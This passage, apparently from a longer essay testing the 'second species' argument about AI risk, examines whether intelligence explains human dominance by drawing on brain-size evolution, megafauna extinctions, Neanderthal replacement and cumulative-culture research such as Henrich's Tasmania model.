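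Hunting explains much of why these animals are now rare. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* found that vulnerability to hunting was the best predictor of extinction risk among 156 Iranian mammals, and that small litters added to the risk. Current numbers can also mislead. Africa may have held more than ten million elephants before the ivory trade grew, and elephants still help determine whether a place is woodland or grassland by breaking trees. This is a real form of dominance, though it depends more on weight and appetite than on intelligence.

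Hunting by humans cannot explain why no ape became dominant before humans did. Large-brained mammals are also rare where people don't hunt them. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* describes a comparison of 656 land mammals in which species with larger brains tended to live at lower densities, especially among primates and meat-eaters. A larger brain needs more food, so the same area supports fewer animals.

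### The partial success of crows

Common crows come closest to combining intelligence with abundance. There are roughly 30 million American crows, and carrion crows and rooks are familiar across much of Europe and Asia. They eat almost anything, including grain, roadkill and rubbish. In experiments that Gregg describes, crows were nervous of a stick that seemed to move by itself but calm if they had seen a person go behind the wall it came from, which suggests they had inferred a hidden cause.

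Crows' intelligence probably helps them live near people, but they also breed faster than apes. An American crow lays about four or five eggs a year, both parents feed the chicks, and older offspring often help. Some crow species with the same kind of brain are much less widespread. The New Caledonian crow, which makes hooked tools, is native to a single group of islands, and the Hawaiian crow died out in the wild in 2002. Gavriilidi and colleagues summarise a comparison of 40 species of crows and ravens in which brain size did not predict which ones could colonise islands.

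Common crows are dominant only in that they are numerous over a large area. They eat other birds' eggs and drive hawks away from their nests, but they rarely determine whether another species survives in a region. Much of their food comes from human farms and waste, so their numbers partly reflect human dominance.

### Whether these animals fall below a threshold

Someone who thinks intelligence explains human power can reply that all these animals fall below the threshold needed for dominance, such as full language. This is consistent with everything above, but it means accepting that ordinary increases in intelligence do not reliably bring dominance.

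Slow breeding suggests a different kind of threshold. If a lineage of apes could not support larger brains until its members shared food and childcare, the barrier was at least partly demographic, and larger brains would not have evolved without help for mothers, however useful the extra intelligence.

Gregg is more sceptical about the value of language and reasoning. He argues that language can't matter much biologically, since other animals do well without it, and that human reasoning may yet destroy humanity. The first argument is unconvincing, because most animals also do well without wings, yet wings let birds live in ways that wingless animals cannot.

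Some evidence could still count against the threshold claim, even though only humans have crossed the line. Its defenders would first have to say which ability matters and how much of it is enough. Otherwise, they could place any unsuccessful animal below the line. If human ancestors had enough of that ability for hundreds of thousands of years before they became abundant or displaced other species, something else must have been missing. Other large-brained human species would provide further tests. Animals with simple traditions could show whether a little of the ability brings a small advantage or none.

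Researchers can also fit a trend to other animals and see whether humans follow it. Isler and van Schaik did this for brain size. A combination of diet, lifespan, newborn size, shared care and group size explained 82.5% of the variation in relative brain size among nonhuman primates, and 86% once they added humans. The human brain is exceptionally large, but it goes with much the same traits as large brains in other primates. Humans do depart from the trend in abundance, because large-brained mammals generally live at low densities, while humans, with by far the largest brains of any primate, live at densities that no ape approaches. This is evidence that something changed in the human line, but humans differ from apes in language, cooking, cooperation and farming, so we cannot tell from the size of the departure which of them was responsible.

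## When humans became dominant

Humans developed large brains and large populations at different times. Fossil skulls show when the brain grew, while archaeology, DNA and the bones of extinct animals show when people became numerous and began to affect other species. If a large brain were enough to make a species dominant, dominance should have followed soon after the brain reached its present size. Dominance here can mean abundance, measured by population or total body mass, or control over which other species survive.

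### Brains and numbers over 300,000 years

| Time | Brain size | People | Range | Other species |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300,000 years ago: early *Homo sapiens* | within today's range | perhaps tens of thousands of breeding adults | Africa | no extinctions clearly due to *Homo sapiens* |
| 50,000–12,000 years ago: spread from Africa | about 1,500 ml on average | probably a few million by the end | every continent except Antarctica | most of the largest land mammals die out |
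| 11,000 years ago: farming begins | today's size or about 10% larger | 4 million | same | wild land mammals far outweigh people |
| 1700: before industry | about today's size | 600 million | nearly all habitable land | wild mammals still declining |
| 1850: industry spreading | today's size | over 1 billion | same | people and livestock weigh as much as all wild mammals |
| Today | about 1,350 ml on average | over 8 billion | same | people and livestock weigh more than ten times as much |

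The oldest fossils assigned to *Homo sapiens* come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco. According to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, their braincase volumes fall within the range of living people. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average braincase volume of 1,499 ml for *Homo sapiens* of the Upper Palaeolithic, which in Europe ran from roughly 50,000 to 12,000 years ago.

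Human brains may have shrunk since then. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts the decrease at about 10%, or 100–150 ml, over the last 10,000 years. In 2021 another team dated the decrease to about 3,000 years ago and compared it with patterns in ants. It proposed that people no longer needed such large brains once they could store knowledge in the group. The University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reported in 2022 that anthropologists Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski had rejected the claim. The 2021 team then revised its data and still found a decrease. Whoever is right, brains did not grow during the 11,000 years in which the human population rose about 2,000-fold.

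Human brains grew somewhat earlier. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, drew on 14 studies and found that brain size increased in the lineage leading to modern humans from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. He grouped the skulls into periods of 100,000 years, too coarse to show how much of the growth came after *Homo sapiens* appeared. Growth after that point was probably modest, since the earliest *Homo sapiens* skulls already fall within the modern size range.

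The evidence that early populations were small comes mainly from DNA. Mutations add differences between people's genomes, and chance removes them, faster in a small population than in a large one. In a population of steady size N, the expected share of sites at which two copies of the genome differ is

π = 4Nμ

where μ is the mutation rate per site per generation. Living people differ at about one site in 1,000, and μ is about 1.25 × 10⁻⁸, so N comes to about 20,000. This is an effective size, the number of breeding adults in an idealised population with the same diversity. The real number of people was larger, perhaps many times larger, because it included children and because whole groups died out without leaving descendants. Chimpanzees carry more genetic diversity than all living humans do, so for much of the past they may have been the more numerous species.

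*Circling the drain* puts the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million. At 50 kilograms each, those people weighed about 0.2 million tonnes. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) estimates that land mammals, nearly all of them wild, weighed about 90 million tonnes around that time. So humans made up about 0.2% of the weight of land mammals just before farming began.

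*Livestock–wildlife interactions* gives about 600 million people in 1700 and over 6 billion in 2003. The average growth rates differ enormously between periods:

- Before farming, growth averaged about 0.002% a year at most, even if the first *Homo sapiens* numbered only 10,000.
- From 11,000 years ago to 1700, it averaged about 0.05% a year, which doubles a population every 1,500 years.
- From 1700 to 2003, it averaged about 0.8% a year, which doubles a population about every 90 years.

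Forager populations can grow by more than 1% a year, so their very slow average growth before farming suggests that hunger, disease or violence repeatedly cancelled their gains.

### The extinction of the largest land mammals

Small human populations may still have had a large effect on other species. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, count 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more in the late Quaternary (roughly the last 50,000 years), of which only 11 survived to AD 1000. The extinct species include mammoths, giant ground sloths and a giant marsupial. Plants, invertebrates and small vertebrates lost few species, and no other extinction of the past 66 million years was so biased towards large bodies. Losses were moderate in sub-Saharan Africa and tropical Asia, heavier in northern Eurasia, heavier still in the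 Americas and almost total in Australia.

Researchers still take two explanations seriously: people and climate. The last ice age peaked and ended during these losses, and habitats moved or disappeared. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compares the two statistically. It lists 177 species of mammals of at least 10 kilograms that vanished, either worldwide or from a continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. For each of 229 regions, mostly countries or parts of countries, it calculates the share of large mammals lost. Uruguay lost the largest share, 78%.

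They then tried to predict those shares. Their climate measures were the change in temperature between the coldest part of the ice age and today, and the speed at which rainfall zones moved across the land. Their human measure sorted the regions into three groups: sub-Saharan Africa, where the genus *Homo* arose; the parts of Eurasia where earlier humans such as Neanderthals had lived or made incursions; and places such as Australia and the Americas, where *Homo sapiens* was the first human to arrive. The published F-statistics imply that climate alone explains about 21% of the variation between regions, human history alone about 64%, and the two together only about 71%.

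The 229 regions provide less evidence than their number suggests, because neighbouring regions share species and the human history consists of a few arrivals on a few continents. Sandom and colleagues adjusted for the similarity between neighbours, but another difference between continents could still be mistaken for an effect of human arrival. Climate does not easily explain the extinctions in South America, though, because an earlier study they cite found that it had the least climate change and the most severe extinctions of the continents compared.

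Svenning and colleagues conclude that there is little support for a major influence of climate on the extinctions. Svenning also co-wrote the 2014 study, so the two conclusions are not independent. Other researchers give climate a larger role, and the disagreement is clearest in Australia. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* compared 659 fossil ages with climate records and found that the large animals disappeared about 13,500 years after people arrived, with no link to how dry or variable the climate was. *Climate-human interaction associated with southeast Australian megafauna extinction patterns* examined both where and when the animals vanished, and attributes the pattern in the south-east to climate and people together.

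Hunters could be to blame despite the gap of 13,500 years, because large animals breed so slowly that a small extra loss is enough to wipe them out eventually. A population of a million that shrinks by 0.1% a year would fall to one animal after about 14,000 years. Over a hunter's lifetime of 50 years it would shrink by only 5%, which probably nobody would notice.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* treats these extinctions as evidence that intelligent agents can outcompete less intelligent ones and wipe them out. The writer David Chapman, quoted in the forum thread *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, claims instead that for hundreds of thousands of years humans "were not more powerful than chimpanzees". If people caused most of the extinctions, Chapman is wrong about the last 50,000 years, though he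 may be right about the 250,000 years before that.

The forum post is also right that intelligent agents can cause extinctions, but it notes that Africa lost few species, probably because its animals had evolved alongside humans. The people who reached Australia were no more intelligent than those who stayed in Africa, so the difference more likely arose because Australia's animals had never met a human hunter. Svenning and colleagues also see emerging evidence that the losses began under earlier human species, before *Homo sapiens* spread.

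### The replacement of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of *Homo sapiens* spreading into Europe. Their brains were about as large as those of the people who replaced them. Tattersall and colleagues give an average of 1,415 ml for Neanderthals, 84 ml below the Upper Palaeolithic average for *Homo sapiens*. That gap is smaller than one standard deviation among people, so many Neanderthals had larger brains than many of their successors.

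Tattersall and colleagues also point out that brains grew larger independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*. Two of those lineages are extinct, and the third, ours, was fairly rare for most of its history. These lineages are the closest thing in the fossil record to repeated trials of human evolution, and they suggest that a large brain did not reliably lead to dominance, or even to survival.

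*Homo sapiens* did not always displace Neanderthals. Our species lived in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but Neanderthals lived in the same region tens of thousands of years later. Tattersall and colleagues credit the final replacement of Neanderthals to symbolic thought, which they think arose late in *Homo sapiens*. Other researchers emphasize population size. In 2011 Paul Mellars and Jennifer French estimated from archaeological sites in south-western France that *Homo sapiens* became about ten times as numerous there as the Neanderthals had been, though critics dispute whether counts of sites and tools can measure population.

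Numbers could have helped *Homo sapiens* replace Neanderthals even if neither species had any advantage in ability. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman simulated this case in 2017. In their model, bands of the two species die out at the same rate, and a randomly chosen band takes over each empty territory. Some *Homo sapiens* bands keep arriving from Africa, but no Neanderthal bands arrive from elsewhere. The Neanderthals eventually disappear by chance, because a species that loses its last band can return only through migration. Replacement is therefore weak evidence that the species differed in ability, though the model does not show that they were equally able.

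"Replacement" is also slightly too strong a word. The two species interbred, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA.

### Mammals since 1850

The change in abundance came much later than the extinctions. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, estimates that wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as people and their domesticated mammals together. People and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, and livestock make up more than half of that. (All figures are wet weights.)

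Sources differ on how far the total weight of wild mammals has fallen. The paper's abstract gives a drop of more than two-fold for all wild mammals and about 70% for marine mammals, mainly whales. Nature Asia's *Human movement surpasses that of all land animals* (2025) matches the abstract. But in *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), a news release from the team's own Weizmann Institute of Science, the 70% refers to all wild mammals, which fall from 200 million tonnes to 60 million. The two versions are compatible, because a drop of more than two-fold from 200 million tonnes could leave any amount below 100 million. Of the institute's 60 million tonnes, 40 million are at sea and about 20 million are on land, which is roughly what African elephants alone weighed in 1850.

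The present weight of wild land mammals is also in dispute. Luca Santini and colleagues used local population densities to estimate that just 158 species weigh 55 million tonnes. In their *Reply to Santini et al* (2024), Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues object that ten species make up about 85% of that weight, and that the method gives implausibly high populations for them. Even with 55 million tonnes on land, people and livestock would outweigh wild mammals by more than eleven to one.

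Estimates for the more distant past are much less certain. Our World in Data gives 120 million tonnes of land mammals 100,000 years ago, citing a 2008 study by Anthony Barnosky. In *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, Manzano, Pardo and colleagues (2023) take the same study to mean about 200 million tonnes in the Late Pleistocene, which ended 11,700 years ago, and argue that even this is far too low. A separate estimate, which its makers checked against methane trapped in ice cores, implies about 800 million tonnes.

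Manzano and colleagues reach a similar figure by multiplying areas by densities. They estimate that 62 million square kilometres could have been open country with 10 tonnes of large plant-eaters per square kilometre, and that another 71 million had 1 tonne per square kilometre:

62 × 10 + 71 × 1 ≈ 700 million tonnes

The total depends heavily on the figure of 10 tonnes, which comes from places such as the Serengeti and the old bison range. These may have been unusually good for grazers. The same source also cites averages of about 7 tonnes for the more productive protected areas in Africa, which would bring the total down to about 500 million tonnes.

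If the high estimates are right, livestock today weighs only modestly more than the wild herds of the ice age did, and livestock and people have mostly replaced large wild mammals, adding far less to the total weight of mammals than the low estimates suggest. The decline of wild land mammals would also have come earlier, with more than nine-tenths of their weight lost before industry spread, because they weighed only about 50 million tonnes in 1850. Under either estimate, livestock and people went from a negligible share of the weight of mammals to nearly all of it in about 11,000 years.

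### Whether the brain changed late or took effect late

Human brains were roughly the same size when people may have been rarer than chimpanzees as when they numbered in the billions, so brain size cannot by itself explain when humans became dominant. It could still help explain why humans became dominant and chimpanzees did not, since human brains were larger throughout. The timing does not refute the second species argument, which relies on that comparison between species, but it does show that a human-sized brain was not enough for dominance.

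Brain size may be the wrong measure if the brain's organisation changed later. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* used scans of the insides of 20 *Homo sapiens* skulls. The early braincases were long, and the rounded shape of living people emerged gradually, reaching the present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. According to *From fossils to mind*, only fossils less than 35,000 years old fall within that range. Archaeologists find increasing signs of modern behaviour, such as ornaments and art, over the same period.

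A late change in brain organisation fits reasonably well with the spread from Africa, the extinctions and the end of the Neanderthals, but nobody knows what a rounder brain does better. Gunz, Tilot and colleagues (2019), in *Neandertal Introgression Sheds Light on Modern Human Endocranial Globularity*, found that living people with certain stretches of Neanderthal DNA have slightly less rounded braincases, and that these stretches affect the activity of genes involved in making neurons and insulating nerve fibres. These genes plausibly link braincase shape to how the brain works, but the differences in shape are small and the study did not show any difference in ability.

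The change in shape also came too early to explain farming, which began more than 20,000 years after the change was complete. People in the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes began farming independently within several thousand years of the end of the ice age, although many of their ancestors had lived apart for more than 10,000 years. If a new mutation had caused this, it would have had to appear in each of these populations at about the same time. A warmer and steadier climate, with more carbon dioxide for plants, reached all of them at once. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that this made farming possible.

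Even if people were as intelligent 100,000 years ago as they are today, steady compound growth does not explain why the effects took so long to appear. A population growing at a steady rate adds few people at first and many later, but the human growth rate was not steady. At the growth rate of the farming era, 100,000 people would have become 4 million in less than 8,000 years, yet *Homo sapiens* took nearly 300,000 years to reach that number. The growth rate rose several hundredfold, so something must have raised it.

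A better explanation is that intelligence was necessary for human dominance but needed other conditions, such as a suitable climate, enough people in contact with one another, or techniques accumulated over generations. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* asks why, if humans are so clever, they took over 100,000 years to work out how plants grow. Another replies that early *Homo sapiens* had already made considerable progress, since they depended on cooking, grinding and other learned ways of preparing food that no chimpanzee could have managed.

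This reply fits all the dates, and it is probably right that no species with a chimpanzee's abilities could have built farms or factories. But it gives intelligence a smaller role than premise 1.2 does. For most of the existence of *Homo sapiens*, humans were a modest population of foragers despite their intelligence, and the Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large, never became numerous. Anyone who expects greater intelligence to bring greater power therefore has to say which of the other conditions the newcomer would also have.

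## How cumulative culture gives humans power

Cumulative culture could explain both why humans became so powerful and why it took them so long. The term refers to knowledge and techniques that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. A chimpanzee that cracks nuts with a stone has probably learned by watching others, but a bright chimpanzee might also discover the technique by itself. Making a hunting bow and arrows requires knowing which wood to cut and how to dry it, how to twist a string that won't snap, and how to straighten and feather an arrow, which is more than anyone starting from nothing would work out in a lifetime.

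If human power comes mainly from this stock of technique, then premise 1.2 of the second species argument, that humans are dominant because of their superior cognitive ability, is at best incomplete. Katja Grace has argued on this basis that an AI would not gain humanity's power just by out-thinking individual people.

### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses stranded European explorers to test how far intelligence alone gets people. The explorers were intelligent and strongly motivated to find food, and they were stranded in places where other people lived comfortably.

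In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King were returning from a crossing of Australia when their supplies ran out at Cooper Creek, in the country of the Yandruwandha people. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern whose spore cases they ground into flour, but moved away after Burke fired a pistol to drive some of them off. The three men then gathered and prepared nardoo themselves. Wills wrote in his journal that he was eating plenty of it but getting weaker. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it in several steps, including grinding it with plenty of water, that seem to remove much of the danger. The explorers apparently skipped some of these steps. Burke and Wills died within weeks. King found the Yandruwandha again, and they fed him until a rescue party arrived more than two months later.

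Hunger and scurvy probably weakened the men too. But the Yandruwandha only had to prepare nardoo as their elders did, and did not need to know anything about vitamins. The case is weaker evidence about what intelligence can achieve over a longer time, since three exhausted men had only weeks to experiment. Someone among the Yandruwandha's ancestors must have discovered each step, by reasoning or by luck.

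### How copying improves a skill or loses it

People tend to copy those who are skilled, successful or prestigious. Learners usually do worse than the person they copy, because they see what an expert does but not the reasons for it, and they forget things. Occasionally, though, a learner makes a mistake or tries a variation that works better. If the next generation copies that person, the improvement spreads, even if nobody understands why it works.

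Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modeled these steps. Each of N people has a skill score, and every learner copies the person with the highest score. A learner's most likely score is lower than the expert's by an amount a, which is large for skills that are hard to copy. Learners' scores vary, and b measures how widely. When learners make very different mistakes, b is large, which helps because some of the mistakes turn out to be improvements.

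He assumed that scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Under that assumption, the best of N people scores b ln N above the average on average, so copying the best raises the average by that much. Copying errors change it by −a + 0.577b, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant that appears because the mean of the curve lies above its peak. Adding the two gives the change in mean skill per generation:

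change in mean skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The skill neither improves nor declines when this equals zero, which happens when ln N = a/b − 0.577. The smallest number of learners that can sustain the skill is therefore

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

For a skill with a/b = 7, the exponent is 6.423 and N* is about 620. For a harder skill with a/b = 9, the exponent is 8.423 and N* is about 4,550. The threshold rises steeply because far fewer copiers do better than the expert at the harder skill, about one in 8,100 compared with one in 1,100.

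Suppose that a community loses contact with its neighbours, and its pool of learners falls from 5,000 to 800. The changes below are in units of b:

| Skill | Learners needed | Change per generation with 5,000 | Change per generation with 800 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easier (a/b = 7) | 620 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| Harder (a/b = 9) | 4,550 | +0.1 | −1.7 |

The easier skill keeps improving, though more slowly, while the harder one decays. A gifted person in the small community can still do excellent work, but the skill usually fades again before anyone equally good appears. Henrich assumes everyone has the same mental abilities, so the difference between the communities comes entirely from how many people their members can learn from.

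### Tasmania and other cases of lost skills

Henrich designed the model to explain the technology of Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal people on the mainland side of the strait had nearly all of those and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and multipronged fishing spears. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for easier skills.

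Tasmania had perhaps 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. Henrich leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 800 learners for each skill.

Other archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in a cool maritime climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, made bows, harpoons, nets and sewn bark canoes in a climate that was colder and just as maritime. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north. In a comparison of the food-getting tools of 23 forager peoples, the Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia and had little contact with the mainland.

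Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reply that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. If they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, Henrich's model does not fit the case it was meant to explain. Henrich allows that Tasmanians may never have had some of the missing tools. He also mentions a proposal that the fish bones at old campsites came from the stomachs of seals, which would mean that Tasmanians had never fished, rather than that they gave it up.

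*The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, an earlier critique, also argues that the model conflicts with data on hunter-gatherers. Henrich and eight co-authors left their full answer on Tasmania to a separate paper, but noted that bone tools belonged to a larger set of skills. Some of these tools were probably used to make warm clothing, which Tasmanians also seem to have lacked. Without the clothing itself, it is hard to know how difficult the lost skill was, so Tasmania is weak evidence for the model.

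Losses of skills are better documented elsewhere. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-western Greenland and killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors did without these tools for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them again. The survivors were no less intelligent than their parents and badly needed the tools. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues describe a sophisticated weaving technique that disappeared from Tonga after European contact, and that women there began to reconstruct from a tattered specimen in a museum. These cases show that people can lose useful skills when few experts are left, but an epidemic that kills the experts is a more direct cause than a small population.

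### Whether larger groups do better

Laboratory experiments can control who learns from whom. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one in which Maxime Derex's team divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student watched a video on making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then tried 15 times to draw one in a computer game. Students could see how well others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. Henrich and colleagues report that small groups were much more likely to abandon the complex, more rewarding tool for the simple one.

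In another 2013 experiment, Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and others had chains of volunteers learn image editing and knot tying from either one or five members of the previous "generation". By the end, the chains with five teachers were clearly more skilled. "For producing fancy tools and complexity, it's better to be social than smart," Henrich said in a news report excerpted by History News Network.

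Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data from Derex's experiment and concluded that larger groups had done worse. A 2019 experiment with paper planes also went against the prediction. Its 543 participants could study planes made by one, two or four people from the previous generation. Planes flew further over the generations only when each participant had one person to learn from, perhaps because comparing several designs overloaded people's memory. The psychologist J. P. Martens objected that larger groups would have gained if participants had known whose planes to trust, for example from the makers' prestige. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Reply to Martens*, call this plausible but say their experiment did not test it.

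Results outside the laboratory are also mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex toolkits. Only two supported an effect of population size, one covering 10 societies in Oceania and the other 45 small-scale food-producing societies. Four others found that only environmental risk, such as the chance that food runs out, predicted toolkit complexity.

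The effect of population size seems more dependable among farmers and herders. Mark Collard, one of the critics, found it in 40 such societies (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*). Even there, it may come from specialisation, since a village large enough to support a full-time blacksmith can have better metalwork even though fewer people practise it. Among hunter-gatherers, *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) reports that risk predicts toolkit complexity better than population density does.

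Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the wrong people. The model concerns everyone a learner can learn from, and foragers in regular contact with neighbouring bands have many more potential teachers than a census of their own band suggests. This is a fair point, but until researchers measure those contacts, defenders of the model can blame any failed prediction on the count.

The other dispute concerns how people learn. Vaesen and colleagues argue that people in small-scale societies learn mostly from their parents, in which case population size would make no difference. Henrich and colleagues reply that children first learn from their parents, then switch to more skilled people when they meet them. Aka foragers in central Africa say they learned most skills from a parent, but boys learn elephant hunting from the great hunters.

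Henrich also showed that if people copy the best expert only some of the time and a parent otherwise, the threshold N* stays the same and change slows down. That result assumes that children copy their parents without loss. If they lose as much as other learners do, then roughly only those who copy the expert count towards N*, so a population that copies the expert half the time would need to be about twice as large.

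Ornaments and other signs of modern behaviour appeared at several African sites between 90,000 and 70,000 years ago, vanished between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned. *The acheulean handaxe* points out that an improvement in the brain about 100,000 years ago could explain why they appeared but not why they vanished. Shrinking or scattered populations could explain why they vanished, but Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that African populations were already shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when many of these signs first appeared.

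Population size therefore seems to be one of several influences on technology, and probably a weaker one than the model suggests. The wider claim that people depend on what earlier generations learned could still be true even if population size had little effect.

### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

If humans owe their success to copying, they might differ from other apes more in learning from others than in reasoning about objects. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested this in 2007 on 105 two-and-a-half-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks included tracking hidden rewards, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing gesture and copying a demonstrated way to open a tube. The average scores were roughly:

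| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, although a toddler's brain is already more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's. The result fits the idea that human intelligence is specialised for learning from others. But a human ran the tests, which probably helped the children most on the social tasks. The children were also at the start of a long period of learning, while many of the chimpanzees were much older. Human adults would easily outscore chimpanzees on the physical tasks, and the study cannot show how much of that later gain comes from brain growth and how much from teaching.

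### Cultural niche or cognitive niche

Two papers in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* set out rival explanations of how humans came to live almost everywhere. In 2010 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", a term he took from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. People reason about cause and effect, so they can devise a trap, a poison or an ambush within one lifetime, while their prey can evolve a defence only over many generations. Language and cooperation make reasoning more valuable, because people can share what they work out and act on it together.

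In 2011 Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued that humans occupy a "cultural niche". They agreed that humans are more intelligent than other apes, but said no individual is intelligent enough to work out everything needed to live in even one habitat. Good techniques accumulate because people copy what succeeds, often without knowing why it works.

Both explanations involve culture and intelligence, but their predictions differ. If people mostly reason their way to good techniques, intelligent newcomers should get by in an unfamiliar place, and skilled makers should understand why their tools work. If techniques accumulate mostly by selective copying, newcomers should struggle without local teachers, makers should often be unable to explain why their methods work, and a group that loses its experts should lose its tools. The fate of Burke and Wills and the forty years without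 kayaks in Greenland fit the second explanation better.

In 2019, Derex, Boyd and others tested whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. They gave volunteers a wheel with four movable weights and asked them to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person had five attempts and saw the last two made by the person before. Over chains of five people the wheels got faster, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. In some chains people could also pass on a written theory. This didn't help, because an incomplete theory led the next person to try fewer arrangements. But the wheel had only a few possible adjustments, so anyone could improve it by trial and error. Asking people to invent the wheel would test reasoning better, but that experiment would be much harder to run.

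Reasoning does matter in some cases. Khanty foragers in Siberia found that their traditional sledges could not withstand the stresses that snowmobiles put on them. One man built a stronger sledge by borrowing features from Russian horse-drawn ones, and Henrich and colleagues report that his design was spreading between communities as people copied it. He had to understand what was wrong with the old sledge, but he did not have to invent either of the designs he combined.

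The long delay between modern-sized brains and large populations also favours the cultural explanation, since brains did not get bigger in the meantime. Pinker's explanation could account for the delay if early discoveries were especially hard to make, but then it also depends on discoveries accumulating.

### Whether culture needs intelligence or produces it

Defenders of the intelligence premise can reply that other animals gain little from exposure to human culture. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were a child. After years of coaching, she could say about four words. Chimpanzee throats are badly suited to speech, but apes raised among people have also learned only a small part of human technique. Kanzi, a bonobo (a close relative of the chimpanzee), learned to gather wood, light it with matches and cook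 food over the fire, but people supplied the matches and the method. Culture therefore cannot fully explain human power, because only humans have acquired more than a little of it.

Kevin Laland, a biologist, argues in Scientific American's *What Made Us Unique* that cumulative culture depends on copying well. His team ran a tournament in which entrants submitted computer programs to control simulated agents in a changing world. Agents could learn what worked by trial and error or by copying others. The winning program rarely made its agents learn, and when it did, they almost always copied. Laland concludes that animals can copy with small brains, as fruit flies do when choosing mates, but need large brains to copy well.

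Accurate copying matters because errors compound over generations. Suppose a technique passes down a single line of learners. If each has a 90% chance of learning it properly, it lasts ten generations on average. At 99%, it lasts a hundred, which gives people far more chances to improve it or combine it with another technique. According to Laland, culture accumulates only above a threshold of accuracy, and humans are the only living species to have crossed it. He thinks our ancestors did so by teaching, which is rare in other animals, and that language may have begun as a way to teach more precisely and with less effort.

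This makes the threshold reading of the intelligence claim more specific. The ability that matters would be accurate copying, which researchers can measure. A small improvement in copying near the threshold could have enormous effects, but improvements well above it might not have effects as large.

Culture may also have made humans intelligent. In the 1980s the biochemist Allan Wilson proposed that animals that can copy useful innovations survive better, so natural selection favours brains capable of it. Laland reports that primates known for copying and innovating have larger brains and more varied diets. High intelligence also evolved separately in capuchins, macaques, baboons and great apes, all of which have many traditions. Skills such as cooking and hunting then provided the extra energy that a larger brain uses.

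In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich argues that cumulative culture is hard to start. A large brain for copying is a net benefit only when there is plenty worth copying, but there is little worth copying until animals have large brains. He speculates that human ancestors got past this point by living on the ground in larger groups, which freed their hands and gave them more companions to watch.

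The primate comparisons cannot show whether intelligence or copying and innovation came first. Large-brained monkeys might copy and innovate more because they are intelligent, and Laland accepts that diet and group living also affected brain size. But if Wilson was even partly right, premise 1.2 simplifies the history. Human ancestors would have gained intelligence and technique together, each making the other more useful. Human intelligence would then be partly a result of the power that people now attribute to it.

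### Bees, chimpanzees and open-ended culture

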